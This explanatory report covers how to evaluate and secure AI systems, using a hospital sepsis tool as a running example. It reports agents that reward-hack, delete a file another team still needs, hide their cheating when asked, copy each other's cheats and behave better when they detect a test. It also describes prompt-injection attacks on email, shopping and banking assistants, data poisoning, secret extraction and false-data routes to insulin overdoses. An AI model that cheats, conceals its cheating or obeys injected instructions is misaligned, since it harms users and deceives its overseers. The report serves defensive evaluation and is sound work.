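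Other evaluations also found problems, so the evidence does not rest on one hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC in outside evaluations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. That version used the same fixed input weights at every hospital. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients' data.

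The second version appears to be considerably better at ranking patients, so the old figures are out of date. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the patients and hospitals differed from those in the Michigan study. The newer study also found large differences between institutions. Precision was low and alerts were frequent, so nurses still face a similar problem of false alarms. The study recommended that hospitals check the model on their own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

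The result also depends on whether researchers count errors by patient or by score. A model like this scores each patient repeatedly during a stay, but many studies evaluate it once per patient, for instance by taking the patient's highest score. If the sepsis tool scores everyone every six hours, a patient who stays five days gets 20 scores, each of which could set off a false alarm. Six false alarms for one patient count as one error in a per-patient study, even though the nurse had to respond six times.

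### Changed conditions and different groups

The Epic results varied between hospitals, and a tool's performance can also vary within one hospital from month to month. A robustness test measures performance under normal conditions, changes something, and measures again. Tamponi and colleagues recommend deciding how large a drop in performance is tolerable, and allowing a smaller drop where errors do more harm.

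*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) expresses the drop in success rate under changed conditions as a ratio. It divides the success rate under those conditions by the normal rate and caps the result at 1. If the sepsis tool catches 80% of cases normally but 60% when the laboratory feed is late, its ratio for recall is 0.75. The ratio should appear next to both rates, because a tool that catches 20% of cases in both situations would have a perfect ratio even though it misses most cases.

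A tester can simulate thousands of changes, most of which will never happen. Hospital staff know which changes do happen. For example, the laboratory manager knows that the hospital is replacing its blood analysers in March, and a nurse knows that staff record vital signs late when the ward is short-handed. The developer can use this knowledge to test a dozen realistic changes instead of arbitrary ones.

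Average results can also conceal a group for whom the tool works badly. If 50 of the 500 patients with sepsis are having chemotherapy, and the tool catches 20 of them and 380 of the other 450, overall recall is still 80%, but it is only 40% for patients on chemotherapy, compared with 84% for the rest. A cancer nurse would suspect this before seeing any data, because chemotherapy can suppress the rise in white blood cells that normally accompanies an infection. A tool that relies on that rise will miss some of the people most at risk.

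The AI Act requires technical documentation to include accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Accuracy is hard to measure precisely for small groups. With 20 of 50 cases caught, the 95% interval for the chemotherapy patients runs from about 28% to 54%, which is enough to show a serious problem but not its exact size. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can't be fully balanced for sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome at once unless it is very large. The developer therefore has to choose which groups to examine closely, and it makes sense to choose those for which there is a clinical reason to expect poor performance.

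### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

A model that performs well for every group may still make unreliable decisions about individuals. Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide whose benefits to stop. A claimant may lose their income because the developer happened to choose that model instead of an equally accurate one that would have continued the payments.

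Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a measure of this for each person, the *conflict ratio*. The developer trains many models and keeps those whose accuracy is close to that of the best one. The conflict ratio is the share of these models that are in the minority about that person:

conflict ratio = min(models predicting yes, models predicting no) / all models kept.

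If 90 of 200 models would stop the claimant's benefits and 110 would not, the ratio is 90/200, or 0.45. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The developer can also report the share of people whose ratio is above a chosen level.

Disagreement among models reveals unpredictable cases only if the models differ in the right way. Frohnapfel and colleagues first used artificial data in which half of the cases could be classified correctly only by luck. Ten thousand models with different settings but the same training data mostly agreed with one another, which concealed the problem. Just 200 models, each trained on a random resample of the data, revealed most of it. The results were similar when they used US census survey data to predict whether people had jobs, with 253 decision trees for each way of varying the data.

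A model counted as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which is a generous threshold. In the employment experiment, the best model was right about 78% of the time, so one that was right about 68% of the time could qualify. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from less accurate models. Accuracy would also be the wrong measure for comparing sepsis models, because one that never sends alerts would easily be accurate enough to qualify. The method works with other measures too, so the hospital could instead require a minimum recall and a maximum false-alarm rate.

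Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act's reference to accuracy for "specific persons" covers individuals, and that conflict ratios are one way to comply. They want providers to give deployers a tool that calculates the ratio for each new person, though they acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act now requires of deployers. The legal argument is plausible but untested. A high ratio is a good reason for a caseworker to examine the file without relying on the model's answer. A low ratio is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because 200 models trained on the same flawed records can all make the same mistake.

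### Rare failures

The sepsis tool misses 100 patients a year, so a hospital can measure the tool's recall fairly quickly. Some failures are much rarer and worse. For example, the tool might attach one patient's blood results to another patient with the same name. The hospital wants to know how rare this failure is, but has never seen it happen.

If the failure has probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

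(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

At this hospital, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one patient mix-up a year, and 30,000 trials means three years of admissions. If one failure occurs during the trials, the required number rises to about 47,000. The company would presumably also repair the fault, which changes the system, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

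All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the company runs 30,000 simulated patients through the tool and gives each a unique name. The test will find no mix-ups between patients who share a name, even if the tool often confuses them. On the real wards, perhaps 1 admission in 100 overlaps with that of a patient with the same name, and the tool mixes up 1 in 50 of those pairs. That makes 1 admission in 5,000, or two patients a year. Adding more simulated patients with unique names would not reveal the problem.

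A ward clerk who has dealt with two John Smiths in neighbouring beds could quickly point out the risk of confusing patients who share a name. The developer could then concentrate testing on those patients. If 3,000 trials with namesakes go without a mix-up, the rate among such patients is below 1 in 1,000. Since they make up 1 in 100 admissions, the rate of this failure across all admissions is below 1 in 100,000. This bound is ten times tighter and takes a tenth of the trials, but it covers only this failure and holds only if the 1 in 100 figure is right.

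### Why testing alone is not enough

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that no feasible amount of testing can provide the confidence required for the most dangerous systems. Its first example is commercial aircraft, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is that it has about a 50–50 chance of surviving another *n* hours. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, which is about 115,000 years for a single system, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

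Aircraft makers address this problem by examining how the system works. If engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then *n* hours without failure justify a prediction of about ten times as many more. The makers can also build confidence in stages. Few aircraft fly in the first year, so the makers need confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours without failure, which takes only about 10,000 hours of tests. The first year's safe operation then supports the prediction for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a criticism from Koopman, another safety researcher, that this approach exposes early users to more risk than later ones, but they consider it ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

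AI developers can't easily do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand a machine learning model well enough, because its behaviour comes from training examples and its inner workings are opaque. They therefore advise relying on the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. For the sepsis tool, one such system might be a fixed rule that alerts the nurse whenever blood pressure falls below a certain level, whatever the tool's score.

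Nobody expects a hospital tool such as a sepsis alert to fail only once in a billion hours, and testing can give a good estimate of how many cases it misses. But testing against even a modest target of one failure in a thousand is demanding. Bloomfield and Rushby say the test needs cases sampled at random from real use, a realistic test environment, and a correct way to judge each result. The results also predict future reliability only if the tool and the way it is used stay similar, which software updates can prevent.

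The more widely a system is used, the stricter its reliability target needs to be. A mix-up in 1 in 10,000 admissions means one affected patient a year at a hospital with 10,000 admissions, but 500 a year across 500 hospitals of that size. Reducing that total to one a year would require a rate of 1 in 5 million, and demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 15 million trials without a mix-up.

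### Agents and repeated runs

An AI *agent* is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and acts through other software. A hospital might use one to collect test results, book repeat tests and write a summary for the next shift. Agents pose a difficulty that simple risk scores don't, because the same agent can succeed at a task in the morning and fail at it in the afternoon.

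A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every run and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A second agent that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the other 5% has the same average, but it completes 95% of tasks eight times out of eight. The second agent is easier to work with, since staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

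Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running each task five times. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score is only useful alongside the success rate. Where the models allowed it, the researchers also turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. The remaining variation came from sources such as server load.

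Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only a little. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when the researchers made software tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

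The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, so the results may not apply to current models. Five runs per task is also a small sample. By the calculation for rare failures, five successes out of five only rule out a failure rate above about 45% on that task. The study can detect general patterns because it averages over many tasks, but a hospital that cared about one task would need far more runs.

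Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall score, because an average could make a rare disaster look unimportant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and keeps all the measures separate. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs start, and doing extra runs where results vary or mistakes would have serious consequences. The required level should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that gets 90% of its shift summaries right may be useful if a nurse checks each one, but it shouldn't order medicines unsupervised.

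### When agents cheat

Success rates are misleading if an agent can pass the check without doing the job. Suppose the hospital tells its agent to clear a list of unreviewed alerts, and the agent marks them all as reviewed without looking at them. The list is now empty, so the software records a success. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*. It undermines one of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions, that there is a correct way to judge each result.

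Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and describes the design of the test. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

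| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, since Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a hospital, because the company designed the scenarios to measure cheating and didn't sample them from hospital work. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

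Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is a poor way to check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, July 2026).

Cheating can also spread between agents, which violates the assumption that failures are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

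When several agents check one another, their combined reliability depends partly on whether their errors are independent. If each of three agents independently made a certain error 5% of the time, all three would make it together about once in 8,000 cases. If they can see and copy each other's work, the figure could be close to one in 20. A hospital that wants a second opinion should therefore keep the second agent from seeing the first one's answer.

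More realistic tests help, but a model may still behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 independent trials, its rate would be below about 1 in 18,000. But OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested as a limitation, and if the model behaves better when it detects a test, that limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

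## How attacks on an AI system become harm to people

A failure rate measures how often a fault appears by chance, but an attacker can trigger the fault deliberately. Suppose the sepsis tool sets a patient's score to zero whenever the blood results contain one unusual combination of values, which occurs by chance in one score in a million. If patients stay five days on average and the tool scores them every six hours, the hospital produces about 200,000 scores a year, so the fault would appear about once in five years. Only 5% of patients develop sepsis, so the fault would hide a real case roughly once a century.

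Someone who finds a combination of inputs that switches off an alert, and who can alter a blood result, can disable the alert for a chosen patient at the first attempt. This is true even if the combination occurs by chance too rarely to worry any hospital. The risk from an attack depends on whether anyone finds the fault, wants to use it and can reach the laboratory feed, and random testing measures none of these. Three million trials without a failure would show that the accidental rate is below one in a million, but would not make the attack any harder.

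The risk of attack can make even rare faults worth fixing. A developer who fixes the 99 most common of 100 faults removes nearly all of the risk of accidents, but perhaps very little of the risk of attack, because an attacker needs only the one that is left. If 500 hospitals run the same software, an attacker can exploit that fault in all of them on the same night, whereas the accidents it causes would be spread over years.

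### The main kinds of attack

An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, which engineers call *poisoning*. If the sepsis tool retrains every year on the hospital's records, and somebody relabels a few dozen patients with an unusual pattern of results as healthy, the next version learns that the pattern is harmless. Patients who have it then get their antibiotics late. The usual defences are to restrict who can change the records, track each record's origin, and compare every new version with the old one on data the attacker couldn't reach. The comparison only works if the test data include the affected pattern. Developers can also remove records that look unusual, but they may remove genuine records too, such as those of patients on chemotherapy, for whom the tool already works badly.

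Other attackers give an unaltered model *inputs made to cause errors*. A fraud ring might learn which answers on a benefits form keep its claims below the threshold for investigation. If the welfare office responds by lowering the threshold, it may stop payments to honest claimants, whom the attackers did not target. Developers can train the model on manipulated examples, but this mainly protects against manipulations like those in the training set. They can also reject implausible values, such as a body temperature of 60°C, but this would not stop someone from hiding sepsis by entering a normal temperature.

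*Prompt injection* hides an attacker's instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email, a web page or a referral letter. The model receives this material in the same form as its user's instructions, and may follow the attacker's instead. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested such attacks on AI systems that process industrial documents, and 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65%) succeeded. On one task, classifying chemical hazards from safety data sheets, 64% succeeded. A worker who relies on a falsified classification might handle a corrosive liquid without gloves and be burned. Developers filter incoming text, train models to ignore hidden instructions, and limit what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

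Finally, an attacker may *extract private data*. A model can sometimes reproduce records from its training data, or its answers can reveal whether a particular person's record was included. If the data came from an HIV clinic, inclusion alone is sensitive, and an employer who learned of it could refuse to hire the person. Developers can remove names, limit the number of queries, or add random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. But removing names doesn't help much when age, postcode and a rare diagnosis still identify the patient, and the noise tends to make the model less accurate, especially for small groups.

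Secrets that a model can see while it works are also at risk. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three leading models secrets to protect, and an automated attacker that learned from its failures extracted every secret from all three. In a test of nine defences, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But a diagnosis is harder for a filter to recognise than a password, because there are many ways to hint that someone has cancer.

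### False readings in medical devices

Medical devices have a long public record of both security weaknesses and injuries. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, combined the two for devices that use machine learning. They concentrated on attackers who feed a device false data while it is in use, which they considered the easiest attack to carry out and the hardest to detect. Their method has four steps:

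1. Draw a map of the device and everything connected to it, such as sensors, phones and cloud servers, and mark how data travels between them.
2. Identify the technology in each part and search public databases for its known vulnerabilities.
3. Search published research for attacks on the type of model the device uses. Many manufacturers don't disclose the type, so the analyst may have to infer it from similar devices.
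4. Search the FDA's recalls and adverse-event reports for the same device, or ones that do the same job, to find out what happens to patients when it goes wrong.

Understanding how an attack could harm a patient takes both the vulnerability records, which show how somebody could falsify a reading, and the FDA's records, which show what a false reading can do. Somebody who doesn't know that a phone calculates insulin doses could mistake a weakness in its operating system for a problem that concerns only the phone company.

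Researchers found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports for machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% involved injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or results that missed a condition. The reports show that bad data already reaches patients without an attack. Nothing in them shows that anyone attacked a device, and reporting is too patchy to calculate a failure rate.

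Researchers examined 15 devices more closely and found that 11 were open to false data, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. They matched the devices and their accessories to known weaknesses rather than attacking all 15, so some may have protections that would stop a real attack. For over 65% of the devices, the summaries submitted to the FDA either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers thought inadequate.

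Five of the 15 were blood glucose management systems, which help people with diabetes control their blood sugar. The researchers rated the worst result of a wrong prediction as fatal mistreatment for four of them. These systems are exposed to attack because patients use them at home, without continuous supervision, and connect them to meters and phones from many companies.

FDA records include accidental faults that resemble what an attacker might cause. A recall of one glucose system covered 126,271 units because its phone app could log the same reading twice. Users of that system also reported readings that were too high compared with other meters. Two other recalls were about security. One concerned a possible weakness in the remote controls of insulin pumps with over 90,000 users. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might be able to connect wirelessly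 and change how much insulin the pump delivered.

Mitra and colleagues traced one full route to harm for d-Nav, software that recommends insulin doses. They started with the injury, hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), and its cause, too much insulin, then worked back to the data. If false glucose readings enter somewhere between the meter and the dosing software, the prediction model gets the patient's blood sugar wrong and the software recommends too high a dose, which the patient injects or an automated pump delivers. A language model wrote out the attack in nine steps. These steps don't take the device's safeguards into account, so the manufacturer still has to check which ones would work.

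### What a clinician and a security specialist tell each other

A security specialist can establish that someone could alter a glucose reading, but may not know which alteration matters. Some simple arithmetic with made-up figures shows what a diabetes nurse would add. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, the target is 120, and the software recommends

dose = (reading − target) / 50.

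The patient's true glucose level is 110 mg/dL, so no correction is needed. If the software receives 180, it recommends (180 − 120) / 50 = 1.2 units of insulin. That dose lowers the true level by 60, to 50 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause confusion. If the level falls further, the patient can lose consciousness.

A reading of 180 is ordinary after a meal, so a specialist who had set the software to reject readings above 400 would have stopped the most obvious false values but missed this one. The nurse would also point out that false high readings are more urgent than false low ones, because too much insulin can injure someone within hours, while too little usually takes longer. The danger is greatest at bedtime, because a sleeping patient may not notice the symptoms. The specialist should therefore protect the evening readings at least as carefully as the software's administrator password,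 which would probably have come first on the original list.

The nurse, in turn, is likely to think of a wrong reading as an accident. Her safeguard would be to ask the patient to repeat any surprising measurement, and this works well against a faulty test strip, because the second strip is probably fine. It doesn't work against someone who controls the connection between the meter and the phone and can falsify the second reading as well. The specialist would suggest comparing the number on the meter's own screen with the number in the app. The nurse could then say whether patients would actually do this four times a day. (Probably not, but they might before an unusually large dose.)

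Mitra and colleagues used a security version of STPA, a method for finding unsafe actions across a whole system. The analysis starts from harm to the patient and works out how an attacker could cause it. The clinician can identify the harm and the security specialist can identify the attacks that could lead to it, so it is a mistake to have them write separate reports.

### When security gets in the way of care

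Some security measures create hazards of their own, which can harm people even if no attack ever happens. Suppose the sepsis tool accepts a blood result only if it carries a valid digital signature from the laboratory. One night the signing software fails, and the tool rejects every result. It keeps scoring patients on old values, as it did when the feed ran late, and raises no alert for the man of seventy.

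Accepting unsigned results without warning the nurse would defeat the purpose of the signature. A better design would show her the result with a warning that the tool couldn't verify it, and let her order another test. But if the warning appears fifty times a night, she will stop reading it. The engineers need to know how often signing fails and to ask the ward how many warnings its staff can handle.

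Emergency access is the most familiar conflict between security and care. Strict login keeps strangers and curious colleagues out of patients' records, but a doctor called to a collapsing patient on another ward may not have permission to open that patient's file. Many hospitals allow "break-glass" access, in which the doctor declares an emergency, gets in at once, and has to justify it later. This safeguard depends on somebody reviewing the log. If the ordinary login is so slow that staff use emergency access thirty times a day, the one person looking up a neighbour will be hard to spot. A faster ordinary login would then improve security as well as care.

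A doctor at the bedside needs to see only one patient's results and recent alerts, so the hospital can also limit the emergency route to those. It can keep other functions locked, such as changing the tool's alert threshold or downloading 10,000 records, without delaying treatment.

Making connected medical devices more secure can conflict with patients' treatment needs. Mitra and colleagues describe a movement among people with diabetes towards systems that let them combine meters, pumps and software from different makers. Combining them can give patients treatment that suits them better, but every compatible product gives attackers another possible way in. Likewise, a manufacturer that withdraws an insecure remote control for an insulin pump takes away a device that some patients may depend on. Whether the withdrawal makes those patients safer depends on how likely an attack is and how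 well they manage without the remote, and a security rating for the remote measures neither.

### Agents that hold email and payment accounts

Prompt injection matters most for agents because they can act on the injected instructions. Criminals are already trying it. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

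In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), attempts to collect private data from a mailbox by attacking an email agent succeeded in 60% to 90% of 20 trials, depending on the model. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested attacks on a shopping agent built on Google's protocol for agent payments. Hidden text pushed the attacker's product to the top of the agent's recommendations in all ten trials, and a different attack exposed other customers' account data in two out of ten. With so few trials, the true success rate of the second attack could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Every payment in the study was cryptographically valid and so passed the protocol's security checks.

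An attacker can harm someone without having access to their account. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness their security company found while testing a Dutch bank's assistant. Anyone could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer next asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show them a phishing message inside the bank's own app, where they would have little reason to doubt it.

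*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out and also hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they attacked, which real criminals usually can't.

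Only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could keep trying, and for every model the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. A single success can harm a person whose mailbox is open to attack, even if nearly all other attempts fail.

Two other sets of results directly show the effect of persistence. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents search together for attacks on 100 simulated tasks.

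| Model under attack | Success with fewer tries | Success with more tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% (1 try) | 78.6% (200 tries) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% (150 tries) | 90% (up to 320 tries) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% (150 tries) | 34% (up to 320 tries) |

The last column can't be calculated from a one-try success rate. If each try against Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured success rate after 200 tries was only 78.6%. Some targets evidently take far more tries to breach than others. The setting also matters, since all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment.

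Kurakin and colleagues also found that a good security test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Three weaker Gemini models failed to attack Gemini 4 Argon successfully on any task within 150 tries. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, it succeeded on 13% of tasks. A hospital that tested its agent against last year's attackers would need to test it again.

These figures don't estimate the risk in Google's products, because the researchers had turned off the defences outside the model. They also chose target actions that were meant to be harmless, such as logging a particular blood pressure after the user had asked for a tutoring session, although a false reading in a patient's record can harm the patient. A model might be less likely to carry out a request to empty a bank account.

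### How much the defences help

Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers had a 2.0% success rate within 15 tries on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting such attacks. By the calculation for rare failures, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

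Defences outside the model can add substantial protection. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time with no defences, 41.0% with a filter on incoming text, 23.4% when clearer boundaries between instructions and data were added, and 8.7% with the complete set. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 tries was still 57.1% with safeguards, down from 78.6% without them.

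A security test can understate how often attacks succeed if the tester does not adapt them to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and none was robust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on one small model. Averaged over several defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether its testers knew about the defence and could change their attacks in response.

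The most promising approach is to limit what a fooled agent can do. A program separate from the model can check each action against fixed rules, such as one that lets the agent email only addresses inside the hospital. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) described whether such checks would stop a strong attacker who adapts to them as still unknown. Companies are using related measures anyway. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before its personal agents act. These controls can also have flaws. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reached a user's entire chat history, which forced OpenAI to issue a fix.

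The simplest precaution for the hospital's agent is to separate reading from acting. An agent that reads letters from outside can draft the shift summary without being able to order medicines or send records elsewhere. If it needs to do more, a nurse can approve each action, but this safeguard is weaker than it seems when the nurse relies on information from the same agent. The shopping agent's customers would have had the same difficulty, because a product at the top of the list looks like a reasonable purchase.

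## Structured methods for finding hazards on paper

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards without relying as much on luck, such as a hospital ward clerk happening to mention the two John Smiths. A team that includes people from the ward goes through a written description of the system and asks the same fixed questions about every part. The team needs only this description, so it can start before anyone has written the software, when changes are still easy to make.

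Two of these methods suit the sepsis tool. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team looks for parts and steps that can go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team looks for actions that would be dangerous in certain situations, including actions by people and by parts that work as designed.

### FMEA on the sepsis tool

The steps below follow the general procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), with a separate step for existing checks.

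1. List the functions. The engineers write down that the tool receives blood results and vital signs, calculates a score and sends an alert. A nurse adds that on busy rounds staff note vital signs on paper and type them in an hour later, a step the engineers had left out.
2. List the failure modes of each function. The nurse points out that when a patient moves to another ward at night, the alert can still go to the old one.
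3. Trace the effects, first on the next step and then on the patient. A late blood result ends in late antibiotics, and a doctor can say how much damage a four-hour delay usually does.
4. Find the causes. The laboratory manager knows that results queue up whenever the emergency department sends a large batch of samples.
5. Note the existing checks. Under the hospital's procedures, a nurse who gets an alert for a patient who has moved must phone the new ward. Somebody who works nights can say how often that happens.
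6. Score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence and for difficulty of detection.
7. Multiply the three scores into a *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

After each change to the system, the team scores the failure again.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) recommends scales that American medical physicists drew up for radiotherapy. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic, and occurrence runs from a frequency below 0.01% to one above 5%. Difficulty of detection runs from a chance below 0.01% that the failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 20%. A high score is bad on all three scales, so 10 for detection means that the failure is very hard to notice. A team that scored ease of detection by mistake would rank the failures that are hardest to notice at the bottom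 of its list.

Four rows for the sepsis tool might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood result arrives late | No alert, late antibiotics | Queue at the laboratory | None | 8 | 8 | 10 | 640 |
| Alert concerns a patient already on antibiotics for sepsis | Needless examination | Tool doesn't read prescriptions | Nurse looks at the chart | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
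| Alert goes to the patient's old ward | Nobody examines the patient | Staff record the transfer late | Old ward phones the new one | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Tool stops working | Nurses check every patient by hand | Server fault | Screen goes blank | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Doctors are best placed to score severity, and engineers can often take occurrence from the system's logs. Detection depends mostly on what staff notice during a shift, so engineers are most likely to get that score wrong without a nurse. If the developer adds an on-screen warning about old blood results, the team might lower the detection score in the top row from 10 to 6, which reduces the risk priority number from 640 to 384. A nurse who has often ignored such warnings might argue for 8.

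Mercolli and colleagues applied the method to a hospital process in which an AI system helps doctors find tumours on scans. The highest risk score, 240, went to errors the model makes because it isn't robust. They got this score by multiplying 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, where a higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice. A hardware failure scored only 5, because it is rare and staff notice it at once. They kept these scores in the journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*. They meant the scores as an illustration, and a real hospital would need its own.

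They also advise teams to ignore existing quality checks in the first round of scoring. This is sensible because an engineer who assumes that nurses will catch every mistake will give every failure a low detection score. The team can add the checks in a second round to see how much safety depends on them.

FMEA starts from single failures, so Mercolli and colleagues combine it with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the harm and branches back to its possible causes. The combination is common in hospitals. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of them together with FMEA. In the scan example, a wrong prescription occurs only if the AI result is faulty and the doctor doesn't notice. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that careful review by doctors can make up for an unreliable AI system, although they would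 prefer more than one barrier.

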